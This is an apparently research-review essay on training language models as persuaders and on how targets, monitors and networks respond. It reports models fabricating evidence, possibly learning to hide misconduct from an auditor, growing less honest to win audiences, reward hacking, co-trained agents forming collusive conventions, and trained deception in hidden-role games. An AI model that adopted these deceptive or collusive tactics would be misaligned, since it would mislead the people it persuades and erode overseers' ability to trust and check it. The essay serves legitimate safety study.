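The auditor that imposed the penalty also measured the result, so a prosecutor could have learned to hide misconduct from the auditor. The human review gives some reassurance because it included models trained with the penalty, which it sampled at step 100, halfway through training.

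The third remedy was to teach the prosecutor to recognise fabrications. The researchers added a second training task with four kinds of statement: real evidence, paraphrased evidence, evidence with one detail altered, and claims the prosecutor had made up. Accuracy became nearly perfect, but the number of misaligned strategies per trial hardly changed. The penalty, by contrast, reduced misconduct without making the model much better at spotting fabrications.

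If the inventions were mostly honest mistakes, getting better at recognizing false claims should have prevented many of them. It may have prevented some undetected, since this measure counts types of strategy and would not show a drop from six inventions to two. But a model can evidently learn to identify a false claim when asked and still not use that ability when it argues.

### Choosing the better of two drafts

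Most companies would train a persuader on something simpler than a juror's probability, such as which of two advertisements people prefer. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tried this with a simulated audience and reported that models became less honest as they became more popular. (The title alludes to a 2014 essay that uses the god Moloch as a symbol of ruinous competition.)

Researchers trained two 8-billion-parameter models, one Qwen and one Meta Llama. The models wrote sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for congressional candidates and social media posts about news stories. The researchers instructed them to stay faithful to the source. GPT-4o-mini played an audience of 20 characters, including Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*, and chose one text from each pair.

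In training, the model competes against itself, although the paper presents this as market competition. The model writes two pitches for one product, the audience votes, and the researchers fine-tune the model on the winning pitch and the reasoning behind it, a method they call rejection fine-tuning. A second method, text feedback, also trains the model to predict what the audience members thought of the two pitches. Afterwards, the trained model competes against the untrained version.

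The experiment tests what an audience selects for, but no rival responds to the model's improvements. The "race to the bottom" that El and Zou warn about is therefore an extrapolation from the experiment.

The gains were modest compared with the 50% of contests an untrained model would win against itself. In sales, Llama won about 56% after training, while Qwen stayed within a point of 50%. The trained models gained between 2.4 and 4.9 points in elections and between 2.4 and 7.5 points on social media.

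GPT-4o then checked the texts for five kinds of harmful content. The table gives the percentage of texts that it flagged.

| Content flagged | Model | Before training | Rejection fine-tuning | Text feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation (sales) | Qwen | 0.91 | 1.43 | 1.27 |
| | Llama | 2.28 | 2.41 | 2.60 |
| Populist language (elections) | Qwen | 26.69 | 30.01 | 29.87 |
| | Llama | 23.02 | 24.45 | 24.97 |
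| Disinformation (elections) | Qwen | 5.70 | 6.97 | 7.23 |
| | Llama | 5.08 | 6.41 | 6.41 |
| Unsafe encouragement (social media) | Qwen | 1.60 | 1.69 | 1.86 |
| | Llama | 0.98 | 1.24 | 1.37 |
| Disinformation (social media) | Qwen | 1.66 | 3.97 | 4.79 |
| | Llama | 7.78 | 6.64 | 5.53 |

El and Zou mostly report these changes as relative increases, which makes small numbers look large. Their "14.0% rise in deceptive marketing" is an increase from 2.28% to 2.60% for Llama, or about three more deceptive pitches out of 1,024. The largest increase is more substantial, with the number of Qwen's social media posts containing disinformation nearly tripling from about 17 to 49.

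The abstract also combines results from different runs. It pairs the 14.0% rise in misrepresentation with a 6.3% increase in sales, but the sales figure comes from rejection fine-tuning, which raised misrepresentation by only 5.7%. For elections, the gain in votes comes from Llama, and the increases in disinformation and populism come from Qwen. Only the social media figures come from a single trained model.

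Some results contradict the idea that models become more persuasive by becoming less honest. With text feedback, Llama's social media posts became more popular while their disinformation rate fell by 28.9%. Qwen's sales pitches became more misleading but did not increase sales.

The measure of "disinformation" is also narrow. GPT-4o flagged any number that did not appear in the source, such as a death toll of 80 where the news article gave 78, but it would not flag a false statement without a number.

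El and Zou repeated their experiments with an audience defined by age, sex, education, income and place of residence instead of by a character's biography. The trained models again became more popular and used more misrepresentation and populist language, but election disinformation did not change on average and unsafe encouragement fell slightly. The type of audience therefore affected what the models learned, even though GPT-4o-mini played both audiences.

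They also tested one result on people. Participants saw pairs of product descriptions, one from the untrained Llama and one from the Llama trained with text feedback, and chose the one that would make them more likely to buy. Participants chose the trained model's description in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%), close to the result with the simulated audience.

This is encouraging for anyone who wants to train a persuader cheaply, but the test was small, with 38 valid participants and 49 pairs of descriptions, all from the sales task. The reported *p*-value of 0.00016 assumes that the 925 choices were independent, but each person made about 25 of them, so the real uncertainty is larger. The test also involved no actual purchases. It can't settle how well results from simulated targets apply to people.

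Training was easy, with each run taking one or two hours on a single processor. El and Zou also tried to train GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's own service, which rejected the election task as unsafe but accepted the sales and social media tasks.

### Paying for each message

A reward based only on the outcome doesn't show which message worked. If a target agrees after six turns, the algorithm credits all six, including any that made agreement less likely. *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) addressed this by measuring the target's belief after every turn and rewarding the change.

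After each reply, they make a temporary copy of the conversation and add a yes/no question to it, such as whether the target now feels more open to the proposal. They read off the probability of "yes" minus the probability of "no", then discard the copy so that the question doesn't affect the conversation. The average over three such questions is the belief score *B*, which runs from −1 to 1, and the reward for turn *t* is

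$$r_t = \frac{B_t - B_{t-1}}{2}$$

If the score goes from −0.8 to −0.2 and then to 0.4, each turn earns a reward of 0.3. The rewards always add up to half the total change, so a persuader can't earn more by dragging the conversation out.

The full reward also depends on how the conversation ends. The persuader gets 3 points for acceptance, 1 for conditional acceptance, −1 if the target stays undecided and −3 for a rejection. A judge model adds or subtracts up to 2 points for the quality of the strategy. The per-turn rewards have a weight of 0.5.

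The persuader was a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model and the target a 14-billion-parameter one. On 120 test scenarios about health, money, work, education and relationships, the persuader won full acceptance 52.5% of the time. A persuader trained only on the final outcome and the judge's score reached 35.8%, and an untrained Claude Haiku 4.5 reached 25.8%. Most of the improvement came from targets that would otherwise have stayed undecided, and rejections did not become less common.

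Doubling the weight on the per-turn rewards made the persuader worse. It raised the target's belief score just as far, to an average of 0.67, but won full acceptance in only 30.0% of conversations. Making the target receptive without getting a decision is an example of reward hacking, in which a model raises its measured score without achieving the purpose behind it.

Wei and colleagues also describe their prosecutor as hacking its reward, but the problem was different. The prosecutor was rewarded for convincing the juror, and it did. This counts as hacking only because the designers also wanted honesty and left it out of the reward. A better measure of belief would fix the problem in Liu's case, but it might make this one worse.

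Liu's persuader learned a recognisable sales technique. About 80% of its first messages contained an open question about the target's concerns. In the middle of the conversation it moved on to detailed plans and requests for a commitment, though nobody had told it to proceed in stages.

The target's design explains much of this. Each target has a hidden reason for resisting, such as a threat to its identity or a dislike of being told what to do, and the persuader has to work out what that reason is. Commands and repetition increase the resistance. If the persuader tries the same strategy more than twice without progress, the target's instructions make it permanently immune to that strategy. Asking questions works on a target like this, much as inventing evidence works on a juror that trusts every exhibit.

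The persuader may also have been dishonest. Liu and colleagues sorted its messages into types and counted concrete figures and documented precedents as "evidence", but had no separate category for made-up ones. None of the three questions put to the target was about honesty or pressure. The researchers suggest adding a question about how pressured the target felt, which would let the reward penalise manipulation directly, but they did not try it.

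### Do the gains carry over to other targets?

The available tests suggest that the training teaches a persuader something more general than the quirks of one model, although the new targets resembled the old ones in important ways. This matters because a persuader that had only memorised one model's quirks would be a minor problem.

Liu and colleagues tested their persuader on two models it had not trained against, using 60 of the test scenarios. It won full acceptance from GPT-5.6 Luna 75% of the time and from Claude Haiku 4.5 45% of the time, compared with 52% for the Qwen target it had trained against. It outperformed all three untrained persuaders against every target. With only 60 scenarios, the gap between 45% and 52% could easily be due to chance, but 75% is well above both.

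Only training the persuader required access to the target's answer probabilities, so someone could train it on an open model and then use it on a commercial one.

Wei and colleagues also replaced their juror with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a model from another developer. The remedies compared much as before, and combining GPT-5.4-mini examples with penalties still offered the best balance.

*Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (Cheng and You, 2025) also works from Bayesian persuasion, and turns datasets of people persuading people into environments for testing and training models. According to a third-party summary, a trained 3-billion-parameter model performed nearly as well as much larger ones, and strategies it learned against an 8-billion-parameter Llama model also worked on Mistral and Qwen models of similar size. This evidence is secondhand, so it adds only a little weight to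 the other results.

In Liu's and Wei's experiments, the new targets were different models working from the same script. GPT-5.6 Luna followed the same rules about pressure and repetition as the Qwen target, and the DeepSeek juror was stubborn in the same way as the original. A purchasing agent with its own instructions and access to a price database would be a harder test.

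## What happens when the persuader and the target both adapt?

The outcome depends mostly on what the target gains from being right and how easily it can check a claim. Simple game theory predicts that the rate of lying will settle at a steady level or cycle around it, rather than that manipulation will keep growing. No published experiment appears to have retrained both sides over many rounds of open persuasion while rewarding the target for holding true beliefs. The closest experiments trained both sides of a sales call, a negotiation or a party game, and some of those runs collapsed.

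The Old Bailey juror never learned from its mistakes. If it had, the contest could have taken several courses. The two sides might escalate, both improving so that each new version beats all the older ones. They might instead go in cycles, with old tricks returning once the defences against them have lapsed, so that neither side makes lasting progress. They might also settle into a stable balance of some lying and some checking, or drift into a private code, where messages work on one particular partner and mean little to anyone else. Finally, the target might stop listening, which protects it from lies but deprives it of useful information.

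### A game of lying and checking

Suppose a supplier's agent makes a claim about a product, and a purchasing agent can either trust the claim or check it. A check costs 1 and always exposes a lie. Trusting a false claim costs 10. The payoffs are as follows:

| | Target trusts | Target checks |
|---|---|---|
| Persuader is honest | Persuader +2, target 0 | Persuader +2, target −1 |
| Persuader lies | Persuader +5, target −10 | Persuader −4, target −1 |

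If the target trusts everything, the persuader does best to lie every time. The target then does best to check everything, which makes honesty the persuader's best reply. But once every claim is true, checking wastes money, so the target goes back to trusting and the persuader to lying. Two agents that always choose the best reply to the other's last move will repeat this cycle forever.

There is one balance point. Let *q* be the share of claims that are lies and *p* the share that the target checks. The target has no reason to change its habits when trusting and checking cost the same, and the persuader has no reason to change when lying and honesty pay the same:

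$$10q = 1 \;\Rightarrow\; q = \tfrac{1}{10}, \qquad 5(1-p) - 4p = 2 \;\Rightarrow\; p = \tfrac{3}{9}$$

So the persuader lies 10% of the time and the target checks a third of the time. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning neither side can do better by changing only its own behaviour. About 6.7% of all claims are lies that the target believes.

The cycle is worse for both sides. If its four stages are equally long, half of all claims are lies. The persuader averages 1.25 per claim instead of 2, and the target loses 3 instead of 1.

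Each side's rate depends on the other side's payoffs, which has an odd consequence. With *c* for the cost of a check, *L* for the loss from a trusted lie, and *h*, *T* and *F* for the persuader's earnings from honesty, earnings from a trusted lie and penalty for a caught one:

$$q = \frac{c}{L}, \qquad p = \frac{T-h}{T+F}$$

Halving the cost of a check halves the share of claims that are lies, from 10% to 5%, and leaves the checking rate at a third. Raising the penalty for lying from 4 to 13 leaves the lying rate at 10% and cuts the checking rate to a sixth. A higher penalty means less checking is needed to deter lying, so the target saves money by checking less, until lying is worthwhile again. As a result, the lies that the target believes rise from 6.7% to 8.3% of all claims.

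A target can do better if it commits to a checking rate in advance. If it checks 34% of claims, a lie earns the persuader 1.94 on average, slightly less than honesty does, so the persuader stops lying. The target then loses 0.34 per claim instead of 1. Harsher penalties do help here, because they lower the rate the target has to commit to. A company could make this commitment by building random audits into its purchasing software. An agent that learned for itself when to check would probably stop checking, because its checks would never find anything.

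The game also shows when a target should stop listening. A target that ignores a claim loses the information in it. If it still does better by ignoring claims than by checking them, it never checks, so the persuader has no reason to be honest. The target ends up ignoring everyone, including suppliers who would have told the truth.

### When does rivalry reveal the truth?

A target could listen to a second persuader with the opposite interest instead of checking claims itself, as a jury listens to the defence. Economists study this with the theory of Bayesian persuasion, which Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow introduced in 2011. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* sets out a version in which the persuader publicly commits to a test before anyone knows the result. The target sees the result, updates its belief by Bayes' rule (the standard formula for revising a probability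 given new evidence), and acts.

The choice of test can be worth a lot. Suppose 20% of a supplier's batches are good, and a buyer takes a batch only if it is at least 50% likely to be good. A perfect test would sell 20% of the batches. The supplier instead commits to a lenient test that passes every good batch and a quarter of the bad ones. Now 40% of batches pass, half of those are good, and the buyer takes them all. The supplier has doubled its sales without a single false statement. Its only constraint is that the buyer's beliefs must average out to the starting belief:

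$$0.4 \times 0.5 + 0.6 \times 0 = 0.2$$

The supplier may also face a rival that gains whenever the buyer declines to buy. If the rival can test the same batches, it can expose the bad ones, and the supplier's sales fall back to 20%.

Ravindran and Cui (2020), in *Competing Persuaders in Zero-Sum Games*, prove a general version of this. When the senders' interests are exactly opposed and each can choose from a wide range of independent tests, the receiver learns the truth in every equilibrium, apart from a few borderline cases. Any sender can reveal everything, so none will accept less than it would get from full disclosure, and because their interests are opposed, none can get more. Any remaining doubt would favour one of the senders, and a rival would have a reason to clear it up.

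The result depends on what the senders can reveal and whether the receiver hears from all of them. Ravindran and Cui show that competition can reduce the information a receiver gets if the senders can choose from only a few tests. *Threshold Tests as Quality Signals* (2021) explains that Gentzkow and Kamenica's later work on competition assumes each sender has access to the full truth. Real suppliers usually know only about their own goods, and in models of that situation some of the truth can stay hidden. *Reaping the Informational Surplus in Bayesian Persuasion* (2020) finds a "stark contrast" between a receiver that sees every sender's result and one that sees only a single sender's.

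### Do these assumptions fit AI agents?

The assumptions of Bayesian persuasion mostly don't hold for AI agents. The clearest failure is the assumption that the persuader has committed to reporting its results truthfully, since an agent can usually make up a result, as the Old Bailey prosecutor did. *Make an Offer They Can't Refuse* (2025) tries to apply Bayesian persuasion to conversations between language models without prior commitment. However, it counts a success when the target says it accepts, so its success rate doesn't show whether the target ended up better informed.

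The theory also requires a target that updates by Bayes' rule, which padding and repetition shouldn't sway. Cheng and You defend using language models as stand-ins for rational receivers. They asked 45 people to review 149 conversations in which DeepSeek-R1 tried to persuade Llama 3.1 8B, and concluded from the reviews that the target's belief changes were reasonable in direction and size. But in Tan and colleagues' tests, Llama 3.1 8B agreed with almost anything. A target can look reasonable in conversations like these without being able to tell good arguments from bad ones.

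Opposed interests are less common than they seem. Two suppliers may compete for an order, but both gain if the buyer overestimates how much it needs. If the suppliers' agents run on the same underlying model, they may also share its blind spots.

Rivalry should therefore help an AI target when the rivals really are opposed, can examine the same facts and can't fake their evidence. A purchasing agent that reads two sales pitches can't be sure that any of these conditions holds.

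### Can training make a target a better judge?

Yes, at least on questions with known answers, but the training has to include good arguments as well as bad ones. Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, showed this with three models from 2023 and 2024. Two small models discussed trivia questions and wrote several alternative replies at each turn, so that each conversation branched like a tree. A reply *y* scored a point if its answer was correct, plus the scores of all the replies *y′* that came directly after it:

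$$s(y) = \text{correct}(y) + \sum_{y'} s(y')$$

The researchers then trained models to prefer the higher-scoring reply, which meant standing firm in some examples and giving way in others. The table shows how Llama 3.1 70B did after training on one kind of example or on both. The last two columns give its accuracy on trivia before and after a user objected and asked if it was sure.

| Training | Adopted misinformation | Accuracy before objection | Accuracy after objection |
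|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.8% | 73.1% | 40.1% |
| Accepting only | 85.8% | 65.2% | 55.7% |
| Resisting only | 15.1% | 43.9% | 43.5% |
| Both | 22.7% | 73.2% | 73.4% |

The model trained only to resist did best against misinformation, but it was much less accurate before anyone had objected. Its results varied widely across the three runs, so the averages are rough. On a test where the model should change its answer on half the questions, balanced training raised average accuracy across the three models from 48.9% to 63.9%.

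Stengel-Eskin and colleagues also found that a trained model changed its answer when it assigned a higher probability to the alternative than to its own answer, and that how confident the other speaker sounded mattered less. This rule is sensible for trivia, but it would still accept a plausible falsehood and reject a surprising truth.

A more recent attempt had mixed results. *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* fine-tuned models on conversations in which persuasion had worked. GPT-4o-mini's robustness reached 98.6%, and Mistral 7B's rose from 35.7% to 79.3%. The Llama models stayed below 14% even after training on their own failures. The score measures only resistance to false arguments, so a model that never changed its answer would score 100%.

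Both studies trained the target once, and the persuaders didn't then adapt to the improved target. The results therefore cover only one round of adaptation, by the target.

### Provers and verifiers

Prover-verifier games train both a prover, which argues for an answer, and a verifier, which learns whether to accept it. In *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (2021), verifiers that trained with untrustworthy provers learned to extract reliable information from them, while those that trained with fully cooperative provers were easy to deceive. A purchasing agent that has only dealt with honest suppliers might also be easy to deceive.

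*Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024) applies the idea to language models. The prover is helpful or sneaky with equal probability, and the sneaky prover earns its reward by making a wrong solution convincing. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) studies a related game in which the verifier commits to its strategy first, and proves that at equilibrium the verifier accepts correct answers and rejects incorrect ones. This result matches the advantage of committing in the checking game.

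The 2024 definition of a checkable answer only requires that no sneaky prover from the same model family can fool the verifier, so a stronger persuader might still succeed. Training the verifier also requires an answer key, which exists for maths problems but not for most purchasing decisions or political arguments.

### Attackers and defenders in safety training

Safety researchers run a similar contest between an attacker, which writes prompts meant to draw out harmful answers, and a defender, which learns to respond safely. In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), one model plays both roles. The researchers prove that if the game reaches equilibrium, the defender responds safely to every possible prompt. The defender can always refuse, which scores zero, so no prompt can force its score below zero.

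In the proof, "safe" means whatever the scoring model rates as safe. The researchers acknowledge that reaching an exact equilibrium is difficult in practice. The proof also relies on refusal as a safe default, which a purchasing agent doesn't have if it must buy from somebody.

When an attacker was trained against a fixed defender, its prompts converged on a few patterns. When both were trained together through self-play, the attacks were 17.8% more diverse, so an adapting target can push a persuader to search more widely. The defender also improved, and attack success fell by up to 95% on some tests.

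*CHASE* (2026) followed a contest like this for three rounds. Across five types of attack the defender had not trained on, the average harm score of its responses fell from 0.272 to 0.162 and then 0.115. The attacker needed more attempts, and its successes became less convincing, with their score falling from 4.79 to 2.38 out of 5. The researchers interpret the shrinking gains as convergence. That may be right, but three rounds are too few to distinguish a stable balance from the start of a long cycle.

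A defender could win by refusing everything, so the self-play study and *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) both mix in harmless requests and reward the defender for answering them. The equivalent for a persuasion target would be a steady supply of true claims that it gains from believing.

### Two learners in one conversation

The closest experiment to open persuasion is a simulated sales call. In *IB-RL*, Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026) trained one model as a car salesperson and another as the customer. The salesperson tries to get permission to add the customer on WeChat, a messaging app, and is rewarded mainly for succeeding. The customer is rewarded for behaving realistically and deciding rationally, as judged by a third model.

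The salesperson's reward rose from 0.30 to 0.32, fell to about 0.25 as the customer became harder to persuade, then recovered to above its starting level, which looks like escalation. The salesperson also improved early on at persuading an older, fixed version of the customer, but then got worse. Wang and colleagues take this decline as a sign that the salesperson was tracking a moving target, but a cycle would also produce it.

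The trained salesperson succeeded in at least one of three calls with 89.6% of new customers, who were played by GPT-5.5, compared with 84.6% for the best salesperson trained against a fixed customer. But it made more unsupported claims after reinforcement learning. The rate rose from 2.5% to 8.5% in the 9-billion-parameter version and from 10.3% to 28.6% in the 4-billion-parameter version. This may be because the customer's reward didn't depend on the customer ending up with true beliefs.

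To keep the process stable, Wang and colleagues updated the customer more slowly than the salesperson and sometimes matched each side against older versions of the other. Without these measures, the salesperson's reward began to fall after about 25 rounds and its messages turned into repetitive templates.

When the two sides shared a reward, they developed what the researchers call "collusive conventions". These raised the shared score, but success with new customers dropped to 38.0%. This is the private-code outcome, although the paper describes mutually reinforcing patterns rather than a hidden language. Separate rewards didn't remove the effect completely. In a negotiation over books, hats and balls, agents trained together reached agreement 97.4% of the time with each other, but only about 71% with copies of themselves.

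Results are similar in hidden-role games, in which a secret minority tries to avoid discovery. In *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models* (2026), He, Li and colleagues had one model play both teams. Training collapsed after about 90 steps, when the model began producing text until it hit the length limit. *Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) had more success with repeated self-play. Its crewmates, who have to find the imposters, performed well even against imposters trained specifically to beat them.

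He and colleagues got their best results against a fixed opponent, so those results cover only one side's adaptation. They do show how a persuader might get around checks. Over 180 training steps, the share of hidden players' speeches containing a known falsehood fell from 13% to 8%, while the share accusing a player they knew to be innocent rose from 22% to 34%. Making checks easier would not have helped against these accusations, because the game record can disprove a false statement about what happened but not a suspicion.

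The hidden players' win rate also improved only against the training opponent, rising from 51.9% to 74.4%, and stayed at 37.5% against a new one. The players trying to find them improved against both. This suggests that trained deception may not always carry over to new targets, although it seemed to in the experiments with scripted jurors and reluctant customers.

Varied training partners might substitute for partners that adapt, but the evidence conflicts. In *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026), persuaders trained against a mix of targets changed beliefs more than those trained against one type. But Wang and colleagues found that a salesperson trained against three fixed customer models did worse than one trained against a single model.

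### The missing experiment

None of these studies combines open conversation, repeated training of both sides and a target that gains from being right. The missing experiment would give the persuader a private file of evidence and a position to argue, which would be true in half of the cases. The target would question the persuader, pay to check any claim it doubted, and then state a probability *b* that the position was true. Its reward could be

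$$R = 1 - (b - \omega)^2 - c\,n$$

where ω is 1 if the position is true and 0 if it is false, *n* is the number of checks and *c* is the cost of each. On average, a target maximises the first part of this score by stating the probability it actually holds. The persuader's reward would be the belief shift, minus a penalty for each lie that a check exposed.

Both sides would train for hundreds of rounds, and the researchers would save every version so they could test each persuader against each target. If the contest had escalated, the newest versions would do best against all older opponents, while in a cycle they would lose to some of them. A stable balance would appear as steady rates of lying and checking. If the pair had developed a private code, the persuader would do well against its training partner and badly against fresh models. A target that had learned to ignore the persuader would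 barely change its estimate even when the persuader was right.

Control runs with one side frozen would show how much of the change came from mutual adaptation. The researchers could also change the effort needed to check, or the penalty for lying, partway through. If the checking game is a good guide, making checks take less effort should reduce the lying, and a heavier penalty should mainly reduce the checking.

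## How does influence pass from agent to agent in a network?

Most influence comes directly from the persuader. In the most detailed experiment so far, agents that repeated a persuader's position also swayed other agents, but over a whole run their influence was only about a tenth of that of the persuader's own messages. A single stubborn agent can still win over a small group, especially if every message has to pass through it. No published experiment appears to show a position that keeps spreading after its original persuader stops.

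These experiments cover the part of a recursive loop in which persuaded agents persuade others. No model's weights change during the experiments, so the persuaders don't learn from one run to the next.

### One persuader or two

*Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* simulates a small social network. Each agent reads a feed of up to ten posts, with recent replies, and can then post, comment, like, repost or follow. The researchers copied the follow links from five real Twitter networks of 18 to 42 members each, and kept no other information about the members. They tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 55 policy statements, such as "All gun purchases should require universal background checks." They ran each combination of network, model and statement twice with one persuader and twice with two, for a total of 4,400 runs of ten rounds each.

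In some runs, a lone persuader argues for the statement from the most-followed position in the network. In the others, a second persuader argues against it from a relatively distant position. The persuaders are instructed to monitor reactions and adapt, so they can change tactics during a run, but they start each new run from scratch.

After each round, every target answers the seven-option belief probe while seeing its feed. When there are two persuaders, the feed shows both sides, so the score should reflect more than agreement with the latest post. The target also sees a line describing its stance, such as "You somewhat agree with the statement", which may make its answers steadier.

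With one persuader, 53.4% of the GPT-4o targets moved toward it by at least 0.10 on the 0-to-1 scale and finished on its side. Adding an opponent reduced this movement, and 17.1% of the targets moved at least 0.10 the other way and finished against the statement. Average beliefs also ended much closer to the answer that the model gives with no network. The models seem to fall back on their default views when they see arguments on both sides.

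A lone persuader could also fail to overcome those opinions. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 both leaned against the statements on cultural norms, such as "Children should always defer to their parents' decisions". This was the only topic on which their average belief stayed below neutral even when the persuader argued for the statements unopposed.

The researchers also report a "tug of war" in the two-persuader runs, where 57.8% of the GPT-4o targets started neutral and then changed direction at least twice, about three times the share with one persuader. This number probably overstates the effect, because small wobbles count as a tug of war once they add up to 0.10 over ten rounds, and because more of the targets started near neutral in the two-persuader runs.

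### The effect of a dense network

A network's density is the share of possible follow links that exist. One of the five networks has a density of 0.65, and the other four range from 0.10 to 0.26. The table shows the percentage of targets whose score rose by at least 0.10, meaning they moved toward the persuader arguing for the statement.

| Model | One persuader, dense | One persuader, sparser | Two persuaders, dense | Two persuaders, sparser |
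|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 22.2 | 73.9 | 64.4 | 48.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.8 | 82.8 | 63.8 | 54.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31.4 | 70.2 | 48.6 | 37.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 51.7 | 68.6 | 68.0 | 55.2 |

A lone persuader was less effective in a denser network, but the same persuader was more effective there when it had an opponent. The researchers suggest that in a dense network the targets' conversations with each other drown out a single persuader, while with two persuaders the extra links reinforce whichever side gets ahead.

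A ceiling effect could explain the dense network's one-persuader result. The researchers set each target's starting belief by how close it is to the persuader, and in the dense network nearly every target is close. Almost all of them therefore began the one-persuader runs in agreement, and a target that starts at 0.95 can't rise by 0.10. The ceiling wouldn't explain the gain with two persuaders, where most starting beliefs were closer to the middle. But the study used only one dense network, so some other feature of it could be responsible for that gain. Assigning the starting beliefs at random would help, and the researchers leave that to future work.

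### Direct and relayed messages

A target can read the persuader's own post, or it can meet the same position after another agent has reposted, quoted or reworded it. *Belief Cascades* counts a message as relayed if the agent passing it on currently leans the same way as the persuader. To separate the two routes, the researchers fitted a regression to each target's change in belief from one round to the next:

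$$\Delta b = \alpha + \sum_c \beta_c x_c + \epsilon$$

Here *x*_c is the number of messages that arrived by route *c*, and β_c is the average change in belief that goes with one more of them. The remaining terms are a constant drift α and an error ε. These are the results for messages against the statement in the two-persuader runs:

| Model | Direct message | Relayed message | Relayed as a share of direct |
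|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −0.0069 | −0.0017 | 25% |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.0055 | −0.0022 | 40% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −0.0037 | −0.0004 | 11% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −0.0050 | −0.0053 | 106% |

Individual relayed messages were often more than a tenth as strong as direct ones, and in Gemini 2.5 Pro they were equally strong. The "order of magnitude" gap that the researchers report is for the whole run. A target saw about 50 direct messages from each side, and those against the statement add up to a shift of −0.22 to −0.32, compared with −0.015 to −0.053 for relayed ones. Part of the gap exists because targets saw fewer relayed messages. In Gemini 2.5 Pro, where each relayed message produced a shift of −0.0053, a target can't have seen more than about ten.

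The direct effects are robust associations, with the same sign on all four models, on all 11 topics and under every set of statistical controls. The relayed effects are less robust. Effects of relayed messages in favour of the statement were significant on only two of the four models. Effects of those against it lost significance when the researchers controlled for the network and topic, and regained it when they also controlled for the target's previous belief. The researchers did not randomise which agents saw which messages, so the relayed effects may partly reflect that a target's whole neighbourhood was already moving in the same direction.

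With a single persuader, the effects nearly vanish. No coefficient for either route exceeds 0.0009 in size, and the signs change from one specification to the next. This is odd, because beliefs changed a good deal in those runs. Perhaps the first few messages caused the change and later ones added nothing.

The starting beliefs may again explain part of the rise. In the one-persuader runs, a target assigned a starting belief of 0.1 gets an instruction saying it has "no strong opinion yet", which the probe would score at around 0.5. If the analysis measures change from the assigned belief, some of the rise does not come from persuasion. Running the same networks without a persuader would show how much.

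### Targets rarely say that they have moved

The targets' posts gave little sign of the shifts. Only 0.18% of their messages stated a reversal of view, and 0.11% stated a hardening, though 12.4% softened an earlier position. The targets also picked up the persuaders' rhetoric. By the second or third round, 94.0% of their messages used a type of appeal that a persuader had already used. Some overlap was inevitable because the list had only six broad types, such as authority and social proof.

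A monitor that reads only the messages would miss most of the agents' changes of opinion. The agents weren't necessarily hiding these changes, since an agent that comments on a post about carbon taxes has no particular reason to mention that it used to think otherwise.

Each persuader wrote out a strategy before posting, but only 72.7% of the types of appeal it planned appeared in the post. Persuaders planned to cite other people's support in 84.8% of cases and did so in 49.6%.

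### The Friedkin–Johnsen model

Sociologists have a simple model for how opinions settle in a group. Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen published it in 1990, building on an earlier averaging model by Morris DeGroot. In each round, an agent mixes its neighbours' current views with its own first view. *Boundary-Value Friedkin-Johnsen Dynamics and Influence-Based Centralities on Networks* (2026) gives a compact version, which for a single agent *i* reads:

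$$v_i^{t+1} = s_i \sum_j w_{ij} v_j^t + (1 - s_i)\, v_i^0$$

The weights *w*, which add up to 1, are the shares of attention that agent *i* gives to each of its neighbours, and *s* is its openness to their influence. An agent with *s* = 0 never changes its opinion, while one with *s* = 1 gives no weight to its initial opinion. If every agent has *s* = 1, the result is DeGroot's model.

Suppose a persuader stays fixed at 1, and two targets start at 0 with an openness of 0.8. Each target splits its attention equally between the persuader and the other target. After one round both are at 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. In the next round they also hear each other at 0.4, which takes them to 0.56, then 0.624, and so on in shrinking steps. They stop where the update no longer changes anything:

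$$x = 0.8\,(0.5 \times 1 + 0.5\,x) + 0.2 \times 0 \;\Rightarrow\; x = \frac{0.4}{0.6} \approx 0.67$$

If the persuader gets only a tenth of their attention, the targets settle much lower:

$$x = 0.8\,(0.1 \times 1 + 0.9\,x) \;\Rightarrow\; x = \frac{0.08}{0.28} \approx 0.29$$

In this second case, the persuader's direct influence accounts for 0.08 of the final 0.29. The other 0.21 comes from the two targets repeating the position to each other. So relays can carry most of the influence even when each one is weak, provided the targets listen mainly to one another.

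The outcome is different if the targets have no attachment to their first view, which means an openness of 1. Both targets' views then end up at exactly 1 whether the persuader gets half of their attention or a tenth, though they take longer to get there with less attention.

If the persuader goes quiet and the two targets at 0.67 listen only to each other, the model predicts that each round will multiply their position by 0.8, so they fall to 0.53, then 0.43, and eventually back to 0. This happens because they still give some weight to their first view, and the persuader no longer counteracts it. With an openness of 1, they would stay at whatever position they had reached.

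### Do language models follow it?

The model describes influence in small groups of agents fairly well. In *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors*, Abedini, Mavali and colleagues (2026) had groups of agents discuss multiple-choice questions for ten rounds and report a probability for each option after every round. The agents never saw the model's equations. The researchers then fitted a version of the model to the reported probabilities, with an extra term for each agent's tendency to keep its latest view.

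Across six models and two sets of questions, the fit explained between 85% and 98% of the variation in the agents' beliefs. Predictions of the last three rounds from the earlier ones explained between 77% and 97%. The fit was worst for Ministral 3 14B, the smallest model.

These figures slightly overstate predictive accuracy. Discussions like these tend to settle within ten rounds, so the last few rounds are the easiest to predict. The researchers also told the agents how readily to change their minds and how forcefully to argue, traits taken from the Friedkin–Johnsen model itself.

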